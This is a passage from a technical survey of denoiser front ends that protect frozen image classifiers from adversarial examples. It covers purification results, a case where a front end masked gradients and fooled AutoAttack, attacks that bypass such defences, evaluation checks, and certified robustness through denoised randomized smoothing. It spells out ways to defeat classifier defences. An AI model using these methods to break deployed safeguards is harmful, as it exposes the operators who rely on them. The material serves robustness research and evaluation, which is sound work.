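For a normally trained classifier, r is very small. The undefended ImageNet classifier that Uesato and colleagues attacked had zero accuracy at 2/255, so r was below 2/255 for every picture they tested. A front end that leaves clean pictures almost unchanged would have to shrink the worst perturbation of 8/255 more than fourfold. That is difficult because the front end also has to preserve the detail that separates a cat from a dog, and some of that detail is no larger than the perturbation.

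The other option is for the front end to redraw the picture so that r is larger and the classifier's output is harder to change. In the extreme case, the front end would choose the class itself and output a stock picture of it, such as a cat. The classifier's weakness would no longer matter, but the front end would have to be a robust classifier itself, with the capacity and training that requires.

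The results of Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that front ends move some way in this direction. Their unrecognisable digits are what one would expect if the front end classified the image itself and passed on the result in a form the classifier could use. In the table, the three classifiers with the shared front end differ by about two points in both clean and robust accuracy, even though one is a large ResNet and another has five layers. When trained adversarially on their own, they differ by 12 points on clean images and by more than 9 under attack. Most of the robust classification therefore seems to take place in the U-net.

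A frozen classifier therefore does not put a fixed limit on robustness, but it leaves the hard part of the problem to the front end. That would explain why these front ends face much the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as adversarially trained classifiers.

### What the training saves

Li and colleagues put the usual overhead of adversarial training at 10 to 30 times the cost of normal training, depending on the attack. Training a front end instead does not avoid this. With K rounds of PGD, each batch needs K + 1 passes forwards and backwards through both networks, at a cost of roughly

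(K + 1)(c_D + c_f), compared with (K + 1) c_f for adversarial training of the classifier

where c_D and c_f are the costs of one such pass through the denoiser and the classifier. Keeping the classifier frozen saves only the computation of its weight updates in the last of these passes. For a single classifier, training a front end can thus cost more per batch than adversarial training, and the front end also adds computation to every later prediction.

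A front end saves computation when several classifiers share it. Vaishnavi and colleagues attacked one classifier at a time, so a batch took no more computation with three classifiers than with one of average size. The overall saving depends on how many more batches the shared front end needs. The owner can also remove a front end at any time, a practical advantage that the formula doesn't include.

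*Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation much further by dropping the inner maximisation. It addresses the case where the operator of a deployed model must respond quickly to an attack, with few examples of it and no chance to retrain the model. The method, CeTaD, puts a pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, in front of the classifier. It adjusts only the transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it, and can work with a single attacked example per class. The classifier must be differentiable because the error still passes back through it.

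CeTaD's transformer can learn to undo a particular attack from a handful of ready-made adversarial examples. Those examples were made before the transformer was tuned, so they do not target the finished pipeline. High accuracy on more examples of the same sort is therefore evidence of robustness only to oblivious attacks, which HGD also withstood. CeTaD may be useful as a first response to an attack already under way, but an attacker who learns of it can run PGD through both the transformer and the classifier, and CeTaD's training does not prepare it for that.

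### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent front ends are still trained on attacked images but not against attacks on the whole pipeline. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) trained a masked autoencoder to reconstruct a whole clean image from half of an attacked one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 86.2% accuracy under PGD and 88.7% under AutoAttack. These figures are about twice the robust accuracy of the 2019 autoencoders but aren't comparable with it, because both attacks were oblivious, a setting that Chen and Lu defend as the practical one.

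The results also contain a warning sign seen with HGD. On CIFAR-100, the defended classifier was right on 76.2% of images attacked with AutoAttack but only 73.7% of clean ones. Chen and Lu suggest that the front end has mainly learned to map attacked images to clean ones, so it subtracts a perturbation even from clean images, which have none.

*FlowPure* (2025) directly compares training on known attacks with training on random noise. Its front end is a continuous normalizing flow, a network that learns to move samples gradually from one distribution to another, in this case from altered images to clean ones. The version trained on known attacks did best when the attacker ignored the front end. The version trained on Gaussian noise did better against a fully adaptive attacker with access to all the weights, apparently because training on fixed attacks fits the front end too closely to those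 attacks.

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, did train against the whole pipeline. They start from a model that fills in hidden patches of a picture, and use the fact that adversarial perturbations make it fill them in badly. To clean an image, they repeatedly adjust its colour values so as to reduce the model's reconstruction error L_rec:

x ← Clip( x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(x)) )

This method uses PGD for defence, moving the image towards lower loss instead of higher. The strongest version uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model (one that generates images by removing noise step by step). MaskDiT is then fine-tuned with a classification loss on attacks against the purifier and the classifier together.

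The evaluation used 200 steps of PGD, with 20 EOT draws per step and exact gradients through the whole cleaning process. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.1%. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, robust accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.6%. These are the best results of any front end described so far, and the attack was demanding, but the evaluation covered only 512 test images.

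The same fine-tuned model scored 75.8% under AutoAttack, nearly 14 points more than under PGD with EOT. Dou and colleagues explain that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, but they still use it to compare their method with adversarial training, where the best adversarially trained classifier scores 63.4%. The purifier's lower score, from PGD with EOT, is a better basis for comparison. By that measure, the two approaches are about level on CIFAR-10, and the purifier is about six points behind on CIFAR-100 (29.9% against 35.7%) and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (55.9% against 61.9%). The adversarially trained classifiers had a million extra training images, which the purifier did not need. They need one pass per prediction, whereas the purifier takes about 30 seconds to process a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images.

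## A front end that passes the standard attack suite and has no real robustness

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a front end that was trained against attacks on the whole pipeline but ended up masking its gradients instead of resisting perturbations. A classifier with this front end kept 88% accuracy under PGD but had 0% under a simpler attack that took a fifth as many steps. A system that chose at random among three such models also appeared robust under AutoAttack.

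### The recipe

Two of the three researchers had worked with Norouzzadeh on the front end trained with a combined reconstruction and classification loss, and they reused its denoiser, DnCNN. DnCNN is a stack of convolutional layers originally designed to remove Gaussian noise from photographs. A skip connection carries the input to the output, so the layers only have to compute a correction to it.

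They placed a frozen classifier with ordinary, non-robust training behind the denoiser. The classifier was either a ResNet or a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then trained the denoiser on PGD attacks through both networks. They modified Norouzzadeh's recipe by dropping the reconstruction terms, which left only the classification loss, and by training for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. Adversarial training on CIFAR normally takes dozens of epochs. The modified recipe worked on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with every classifier they tried.

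The tests used 500 random images from each CIFAR dataset, with a budget of 8/255, and 200 from ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives 99% confidence intervals, except where an attack succeeded on every image.

| Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 alone | 91 ± 3% | 0% | not run | 1 ± 0% | 3 ± 2% | not run |
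| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with front end | 91 ± 3% | 88 ± 4% | 75 ± 5% | 1 ± 1% | 5 ± 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ViT alone | 83 ± 7% | 0% | not run | 18 ± 8% | 60 ± 9% | not run |
| ImageNet, ViT with front end | 82 ± 8% | 79 ± 8% | 48 ± 9% | 21 ± 8% | 62 ± 9% | 0% |

PGD took 50 steps from each of five starting points, so too few steps or starting points do not explain its failure. Zero-order PGD takes the same kind of step but estimates the gradient from queries. It measures the loss with a block of colour values raised by a small amount α, and again with the block lowered by α from its original values, then divides the difference by 2α.

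Neither Square nor zero-order PGD uses the network's gradients, and both were about as effective with the front end as without it. The front end had therefore left the classifier's decisions almost unchanged and altered mainly the gradients. The full AutoAttack includes Square, so it would have revealed this single model's lack of robustness, but an evaluation with only the suite's gradient attacks would have given a robust accuracy of 75%. At the end of 2023, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, the measure this public leaderboard uses to rank defences.

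### Going around the front end

By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD follows is

∇ₓ L(f(D(x)), y) = J_D(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = D(x)

where J_D(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's outputs with respect to its inputs. This front end returns nearly the same picture it receives, so Boytsov and colleagues used BPDA with the denoiser left out of the gradient:

∇ₓ L(f(x), y)

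The attack works far better without DnCNN's derivative, even though the derivative is easy to compute. Ten steps from each of five starting points were enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

Their second, simpler method was to run AutoAttack's versions of PGD on the bare classifier and pass the resulting pictures to the defended model. These are the pictures an oblivious attacker would produce. This front end fails against them, although it withstands PGD run through the whole pipeline. HGD showed the reverse pattern because it alters its input heavily, which disrupts perturbations aimed at the classifier alone, while this DnCNN passes them on almost intact. A careful evaluation therefore has to include both kinds of attack.

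### Three models chosen at random

Boytsov and colleagues combined three models of the same design into a randomized ensemble to defeat the query attacks as well. The system picks one of the three at random for each prediction or gradient request. In the next table, the AutoAttack column combines Square with the suite's gradient attacks, which use EOT to average over the random draws.

| Ensemble of three | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Square alone | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
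|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 without front ends | 92 ± 3% | 2 ± 2% | not run | 76 ± 5% | 66 ± 6% | not run |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with front ends | 91 ± 4% | 89 ± 4% | 70 ± 6% | 74 ± 5% | 64 ± 5% | 3 ± 2% |
| ImageNet, ViT without front ends | 83 ± 7% | 0% | not run | 18 ± 7% | 58 ± 10% | not run |
| ImageNet, ViT with front ends | 82 ± 8% | 80 ± 7% | 63 ± 9% | 69 ± 9% | 68 ± 9% | 0% |

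Square decides whether to keep a change by comparing the scores from successive queries. When each query goes to one of three models at random, two in a row reach the same model only a third of the time. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the change with the difference between two models, so the search discards useful changes and keeps useless ones. Zero-order PGD has the same problem, because it subtracts one model's loss from another's. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square to be immune to gradient masking, but this does not protect it from randomness.

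Ordinary PGD takes each gradient from a single model and does not compare scores. Because the three models share an architecture, a step that harms one usually harms the others. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble without front ends therefore fell to PGD, although it withstood Square. The single model with a front end withstood PGD but not Square, and the ensemble with front ends withstood both.

On ImageNet, three ViTs without front ends did no better against the Square attack than one ViT. The scores are so close that the three ViTs were probably copies of the same downloaded network. If so, small differences between the three front ends raised accuracy under Square from 18% to 69%.

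Boytsov and colleagues also tested whether AutoAttack is weak against randomized ensembles in general. They built ensembles without front ends from three different architectures and trained them adversarially. In the least robust ensemble, the members averaged 30% accuracy when attacked individually with PGD. The whole ensemble kept 64% accuracy under PGD but 29% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is therefore effective against randomized ensembles when gradients aren't masked, and the front-end ensemble withstood it by combining randomization with gradient masking.

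A user could easily miss this lack of robustness. When AutoAttack detects a randomized model, it prints a warning and recommends another version of the suite. That version contains only gradient attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square themselves. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, but a researcher can still run AutoAttack on one and publish the result.

### A robust classifier makes the error larger

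Boytsov and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with classifiers that had been adversarially trained before they were frozen. They again attacked 500 images with a budget of 8/255, and for the adaptive attack they used the one that transfers images from the bare classifier.

| Budget in the classifier's training | Clean | AutoAttack on the ensemble | Adaptive attack on the ensemble |
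|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8 ± 2.5% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0 ± 2.8% | 35.6 ± 4.3% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2 ± 3.5% | 45.2 ± 4.4% |

For the first ensemble, AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by at least 72 percentage points. The stated 99% confidence intervals look too narrow. The usual formula gives ±3.3 points for the 90.8% and ±4.4 for the 18.2%, but these wider intervals make no practical difference to a gap this large.

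AutoAttack also ranks the three ensembles in reverse order of robustness, so the one with the highest score is the easiest to break. Most of the 45.2% in the last row comes from the adversarially trained classifier and would remain without the front end.

### Checks for any front end

Boytsov and colleagues give three signs that their front ends mask gradients. Each can serve as a check on other front ends.

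1. **Raise ε and watch the accuracy.** With a budget covering the whole colour range, an attacker can replace any picture with any other, so a working attack must bring accuracy to zero. For the models with front ends, accuracy fell slowly and stayed above zero even at that budget. For adversarially trained models without one, it fell quickly.
2. **Compare query attacks with gradient attacks.** An attacker with gradients has more information and should do better. On three adversarially trained ResNets without front ends, PGD left 42% to 53% accuracy and zero-order PGD left 53% to 65%, measured on 2,000 images. A front end that does worse against queries than against gradients is probably masking its gradients.
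3. **Attack around the front end.** Compute gradients on the classifier alone, and separately transfer finished adversarial examples from the bare classifier. If either attack beats PGD through the pipeline, the PGD score says little about robustness.

The second check can miss masking in a randomized model. The gradient attacks left the ensemble with 92.4% accuracy, and adding Square lowered it only to 90.8%. The third check works best when the front end changes its input only slightly. For a front end that redraws the picture, as HGD does, the evaluator needs a closer stand-in, such as a similar front end they have trained themselves.

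These comparisons have also revealed masking in other defences. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that the rival methods CAAA and SODEF did worse against query attacks than against AutoAttack's white-box attacks, CAAA against Square and SODEF against a different one. Giving AutoAttack more steps and restarts also lowered SODEF's accuracy by about nine points, while the accuracy of most other methods hardly changed.

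The attack itself also needs testing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used a unit test that replaces and retrains the classifier's last layer so that every test picture has an adversarial example within the budget. A sound attack should then succeed on every picture, but the attack from the defence's original evaluation succeeded on only 60%.

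They also had to fix a bug in their first version, which measured each stage of the attack from the end of the previous stage and so allowed perturbations up to ten times the budget. They now save the finished images and measure them with a separate program, a precaution that would be useful in any evaluation of a front end.

### Why a differentiable network misleads the attacker

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) summarises the three kinds of useless gradient that Athalye and colleagues identified. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or a numerical fault. Stochastic gradients depend on random choices made at test time, and vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. A single model with a DnCNN front end makes no random choices and has no component known to shatter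 gradients. Its skip connection and normalisation layers are standard ways of keeping gradients usable.

A numerical fault is still possible. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that some ordinary ballot-reading networks were so confident in their answers that their gradients were rounded to zero. Boytsov and colleagues looked for such faults by tracing the gradients in 50-step PGD attacks on ResNet-152 models. With or without the front end, no gradients were infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value. With the front end, the tails of the distribution were more extreme by one or two orders of magnitude. They saw no apparent anomaly in this. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so checking sizes cannot show whether the gradients point in useful directions.

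A front end can be close to the identity and still have derivatives that are far from it. Take a single colour value and let

D(x) = x + a · sin(30x / a), with a = 0.5/255

The output never differs from the input by more than half a colour step, but the slope is 1 + 30 cos(30x / a), which swings between −29 and 31 and has the wrong sign 49% of the time. PGD would therefore do little better than choosing the direction of each step at random. An attack based on differences would work, because measuring D eight colour steps to either side of x gives an average slope within about 6% of the correct value. BPDA would also work, because it replaces the slope with 1.

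Fine ripples of this kind would fit the results for the single models, including the more extreme gradients. But no one has shown that DnCNN contains them, and it is hard to see how less than an epoch of training at such a low learning rate could produce them. With images, each output value depends on many inputs, so many slight irregularities might together have the same effect.

There is also the question of why training would lead to such a network. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) sets out an explanation that goes back to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The training attack finds some perturbed picture x_adv, and training lowers the loss on it. In a robust model, the worst loss within the budget is low as well. Training can instead reach a "degenerate global minimum", where

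L(f(x_adv), y) ≪ max L(f(x′), y), taken over all x′ within the budget

Such minima are well known from training with the one-step fast gradient sign method, which can curve the loss surface so sharply around each image that the gradient points the wrong way. The standard remedy is to train with PGD. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found this sharp curvature after one-step training but not after PGD training. Boytsov and colleagues trained with PGD and still got severe gradient masking.

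Perhaps the effect arises because the classifier is frozen. Making a front end robust when the classifier behind it is brittle takes far more than very small weight changes, but disturbing the gradients may take much less. This would explain why the effect appears so early in training, but testing it would require following the same front end over many epochs and at higher learning rates.

Multi-step adversarial training can also produce misleadingly high PGD scores in a network without a front end. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a popular form of this training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with different random seeds. One run scored 28.7% under ten-step PGD but 12.2% under Square and 10.4% under the full AutoAttack.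 A normal run scored 24.4%, 24.3% and 20.3% on the same three attacks. The faulty run also had a much more rugged loss surface. They conclude that the network had overfitted to the training attack, settling where gradient attacks make little progress.

That explanation may also apply to the front ends, but the learning rates were very different. In the TRADES experiments, masking became more likely at higher learning rates. With one setting, it appeared in all ten runs at a rate of 0.05 and in none at 0.01. Boytsov and colleagues found masking in every model at a rate thousands of times lower. One could compare the two cases by measuring how well the gradient signs agree from one PGD step to the next, since Li, Liang and colleagues found that this agreement changed sharply when masking began.

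The only earlier case that Boytsov and colleagues found in a fully differentiable convolutional network involved training with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the training data, and it occurred only on MNIST and at low accuracy. A newer candidate is *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), which reports that classifiers trained by reinforcement learning have small gradients with unstable directions, so PGD fails within a practical number of steps. The paper presents this as making attacks harder, but notes that attackers could still succeed with other losses or a surrogate model. One would also expect masking to produce small, unstable gradients.

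### How far AutoAttack can be trusted

Before this experiment, Tramèr and colleagues had mentioned that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several defences, without examining why. In the published version of their paper, Boytsov and colleagues say their main aim was to expose AutoAttack's weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure in another group's defence. "Ensemble everything everywhere" classifies several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. At 8/255, its accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, but 10.9% and 13.6% under adaptive attacks, measured on 100 images each. The most important step resembled the bypass of the DnCNN front end. The rule that combined the layers' predictions was masking the gradients, so Zhang and colleagues attacked a version that used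 a plain average instead, then tested the resulting images on the original defence. On CIFAR-10, this alone reduced accuracy from 54.0% under PGD to 32.6%. Averaging over random draws, taking more steps and changing the loss reduced it further to 10.9%.

The defence had also seemed trustworthy because attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target class, as attacks on robust models often do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such features are not evidence of robustness.

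Even *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a study of gradient masking, used AutoAttack as the closest available measure of true robustness when deciding which defences mask their gradients. By that standard, the front-end ensembles would have looked robust. AutoAttack remains the usual benchmark, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it RobustBench's standard tool. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature on robustness testing, describes the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving".

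Boytsov and colleagues also consider randomized ensembles as a practical defence. Randomization makes attacks harder for someone who can only send queries, since Square and zero-order PGD left most images correctly classified. But the attacker could repeat each query and average the answers, or download a similar classifier and transfer attacks from it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports that the usual PGD-based attacks also overestimate the robustness of other randomized ensembles, and that an attack designed for such ensembles succeeds. Keeping the random choices secret is unlikely to help much for front ends built on public classifiers, because the transfer attack that left 18.2% accuracy did not require knowledge of them.

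## A custom denoiser with a provable guarantee: denoised smoothing, 2020

The robustness of the front ends described so far has only been measured, not proved. In 2020 Salman and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, gave frozen classifiers a guarantee that no attack can overturn. The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, and the denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the defender adds. One of their denoisers was DnCNN, the design that later misled PGD in Boytsov and colleagues' experiments.

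### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the picture:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ), with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η adds to each colour value an independent random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 colour steps, enough to make a photograph look like a badly tuned television picture.

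The vote is stable because neighbouring pictures have nearly the same noisy copies. Suppose σ is 0.25 and an attacker moves a picture by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. The noisy copies of the original and attacked pictures then follow distributions that share 84% of their probability, however many colour values the picture has. The base classifier treats a noisy copy the same way whichever picture it came from, so no class can gain or lose more than 16 percentage points of the vote. If "panda" had 90% of the votes before the attack, it still has at least 74% afterwards.

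Earlier guarantees of this kind were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify.

### Where the radius comes from

Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label c_A with probability p_A, and each other label with probability at most p_B. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. The guarantee has to hold for every f with these probabilities, so Cohen and colleagues look for the f whose vote δ shifts furthest from c_A.

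The shift makes some noisy pictures more common and others rarer. For a noisy picture z, the ratio of its probability density after the shift to its density before is

exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. Noisy pictures become more common on the side the attacker moves towards and rarer on the opposite side.

The worst f therefore gives the label c_A to the pictures with the lowest ratio of probability after the shift to probability before it. These pictures lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, placed so that this side holds exactly p_A of the noisy copies of x. Any other f with the same p_A must leave out part of this side and include an equally probable part beyond the boundary. The pictures beyond the boundary have a higher ratio, so the exchange can only raise the probability of c_A after the shift. The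 same argument proves the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

Only the direction of δ matters now, and along it the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the shift moves the centre of the noise towards it by ‖δ‖. The label c_A keeps a share of the vote of at least

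Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

By the same reasoning, the share of any rival rises to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ )

The label c_A still wins if the first number exceeds the second. Since Φ is an increasing function, this means Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.32. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.2, c_A still gets at least 68% of the vote and every rival gets at most 32%. The two bounds meet at 50% when the attacker moves the picture by 0.32.

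R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed without knowing more about f than p_A and p_B. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed label changes. For a two-class classifier with a flat boundary, R is exactly the distance from x to that boundary.

Salman, Yang and colleagues give a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They show that Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between two classes' values can then shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with guaranteed limits on how fast their outputs change, uses this derivation to include smoothing among them.

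Neither proof uses f's architecture, training or gradients. The base classifier f may be a network with a billion weights, a service that only returns labels, or a denoiser followed by a frozen classifier. The only requirement is that the same f, deterministic or randomized, labels all the noisy copies.

### Sampling, and when the system abstains

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure has four steps.

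1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh set of n noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and a certified radius.

The procedure uses a fresh set because a label chosen for being frequent in one sample tends to be more frequent there than it is overall. The last step treats all the other classes as a single class with probability p_B = 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound in place of p_A.

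Consider the best case at σ = 0.25, in which all 100,000 copies receive the same label. If the true probability is p, this happens with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The lower bound is the p at which that probability falls to 0.001:

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 0.25 × 3.81 ≈ 0.95

With this many samples, no picture can have a certified radius of 1.0 at this σ, even if f returns the same label for every picture and the true radius is infinite. The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of samples. A radius of 1.0 would take about 218,000 copies, all given the same label, and a radius of 1.25 would take about 24 million.

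Treating all rival classes as one also loses some certificates. Suppose the correct class receives 45% of the votes and eleven others receive 5% each. The smoothed classifier is right, and the full formula gives a radius of 0.19 at σ = 0.25, but the procedure abstains because 45% is below one half. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, point out that this creates a gap between clean and certified accuracy even at radii close to zero.

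Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Predicting a label without a radius took them 0.15 seconds, because it needs perhaps 100 copies and a statistical test of whether the leading label is really ahead of the second. The system abstains if the test is inconclusive, which happened on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may leave the correct label so slightly ahead that the system abstains most of the time, although it will hardly ever return a wrong label. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the number of samples among the method's main limitations.

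### A denoiser for noise the defender has chosen

The guarantee also holds for an ordinary classifier, but the radius is usually tiny or the label wrong, because such a classifier cannot classify noisy pictures accurately. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of 97, about a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. Clean training photographs contain nothing like this noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy pictures from the start.

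Salman and colleagues left the classifier frozen and put a denoiser between the noise and the classifier:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(D(x + η)) = c )

They call this denoised smoothing. Others had already combined smoothing with an autoencoder, but they also retrained the classifier.

Denoised smoothing gives the denoiser a different task from earlier front ends, though the formula looks similar. HGD had to remove perturbations chosen by an attacker, and it failed as soon as the attacker took the denoiser into account. In denoised smoothing, the defender fixes the noise distribution in advance and the attacker cannot alter it, so the defender can generate unlimited training examples of the kind the denoiser will receive. For an attacked picture x + δ, the denoiser receives x + δ + η and has to remove only the noise η. The attacker's δ can remain, because the certificate already allows for it.

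The system must add noise before cleaning the picture for the guarantee to apply to changes in the original input, x. If it cleaned the picture first and added noise afterwards, the same proof would cover only small changes to the cleaned picture, D(x). An attacker changes x, and a small change to x can cause a large change to D(x), as the earlier front ends showed.

An attacker who knows the whole system can use all the methods that broke HGD, and Salman and colleagues' 2019 paper describes how to direct them at a smoothed classifier. The attacker draws m noisy copies, averages the probability F_y that the base classifier gives to the correct class y, and runs PGD on

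−log( (1/m) Σ F_y(x + δ + ηᵢ) )

Taking the logarithm after averaging matters because each copy has only one vote. An earlier attack averaged the logarithms, which rewards an attacker for making a few copies extremely wrong. Correcting the loss and using up to 128 copies made the attack much stronger. Still, no attack can change the smoothed label within a valid certified radius, because the proof covers every δ within that radius, however the attacker found it.

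Gradient masking cannot inflate the result either, because certification only counts labels. A denoiser that disrupts gradients without helping the classifier label noisy pictures does not increase the certified radius, and a poor denoiser shrinks it by lowering p_A. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling, which has at most a one in a thousand chance of producing too large a radius for any given picture.

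### Training for the picture or for the label

Salman and colleagues compared two losses. The first is the mean squared error, the usual objective for image denoisers:

L_MSE = E ‖ D(x + η) − x ‖²

It needs clean pictures but no labels and no classifier. The second is the stability loss, which compares labels instead of pixels:

L_stab = E [ CE( F(D(x + η)), f(x) ) ]

Here F gives the frozen classifier's probabilities for all classes, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when F puts most of its probability on the target label. The target f(x) is the label that the frozen classifier gives to the clean picture, right or wrong, so this loss doesn't need human labels either. Using the true labels instead made little difference. The stability loss is very similar to the loss for the class-label-guided version of HGD, but it uses random noise instead of ready-made attacks.

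The two losses also work in sequence. Training on the mean squared error gives the denoiser a good starting point, and further training on the stability loss adapts it to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, training DnCNN on the stability loss from scratch took 600 passes through the data and nearly ten hours on one graphics card. Training on the mean squared error took 47 minutes, and the stability training that followed took another 19. On ImageNet, the first stage took about nine hours on four cards, and the second, with a ResNet-50, took another 42 hours. Salman and colleagues did not try the stability loss from scratch on ImageNet because of the computation required.

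Stability training from scratch gave the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, combining stability training with mean squared error beat mean squared error alone at every noise level tested.

### Why worse-looking pictures get better labels

The denoisers that gave the best certificates produced less natural pictures. Salman and colleagues show a photograph of an elephant with noise at σ = 1.0. The denoiser trained on the mean squared error returns a fairly natural elephant, while the one with additional stability training leaves strange artefacts, even though the classifier does better with its output.

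Part of the reason is that the denoiser is trained to minimise mean squared error. Many clean pictures could have led to the same noisy one, and the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) describes the resulting gap between these averages and natural images. If the noise hides which way the creases run in an elephant's skin, the average shows smooth grey. A person still sees an elephant, but a classifier trained on sharp photographs may have relied on the creases.

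The stability loss is low for any pattern that leads the classifier to the right label, including patterns that no photograph contains, so it does not favour smooth grey. HGD's guided denoisers added visible noise for the same reason, and Vaishnavi and colleagues' front end produced unrecognisable digits.

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, give a more general account and prove it for two classes. They ask how low a fixed classifier's error can go when the restored picture's distortion and unnaturalness are both limited. Tightening either limit can only raise the lowest achievable error or leave it unchanged. The theorem doesn't give the size of the conflict for elephants, but it supports training a denoiser for the classifier it will serve. The strange appearance also does no harm here, since the system discards each cleaned picture after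 using it for a vote.

The same paper also shows that no processing of a noisy picture can reduce the error of the best possible classifier for it, because processing cannot add information about the original. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend training a classifier directly on noisy pictures when the kind of noise is known. In randomized smoothing the noise is known exactly, so their recommendation applies, and it matches what Cohen and colleagues do. A denoiser makes sense in this setting only because the defender cannot or does not want to change the classifier.

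### Results with a differentiable classifier

The table below gives certified accuracy, in per cent, for a defender who can pass gradients through the frozen classifier. The noise-trained classifiers follow Cohen and colleagues' method and are the upper reference point. For classifiers that answer only queries, including four commercial services, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on surrogate classifiers.

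| ℓ2 radius | ImageNet, no denoiser | ImageNet, denoiser | ImageNet, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, no denoiser | CIFAR-10, denoiser | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 50 | 62 | 7 | 56 | 59 |
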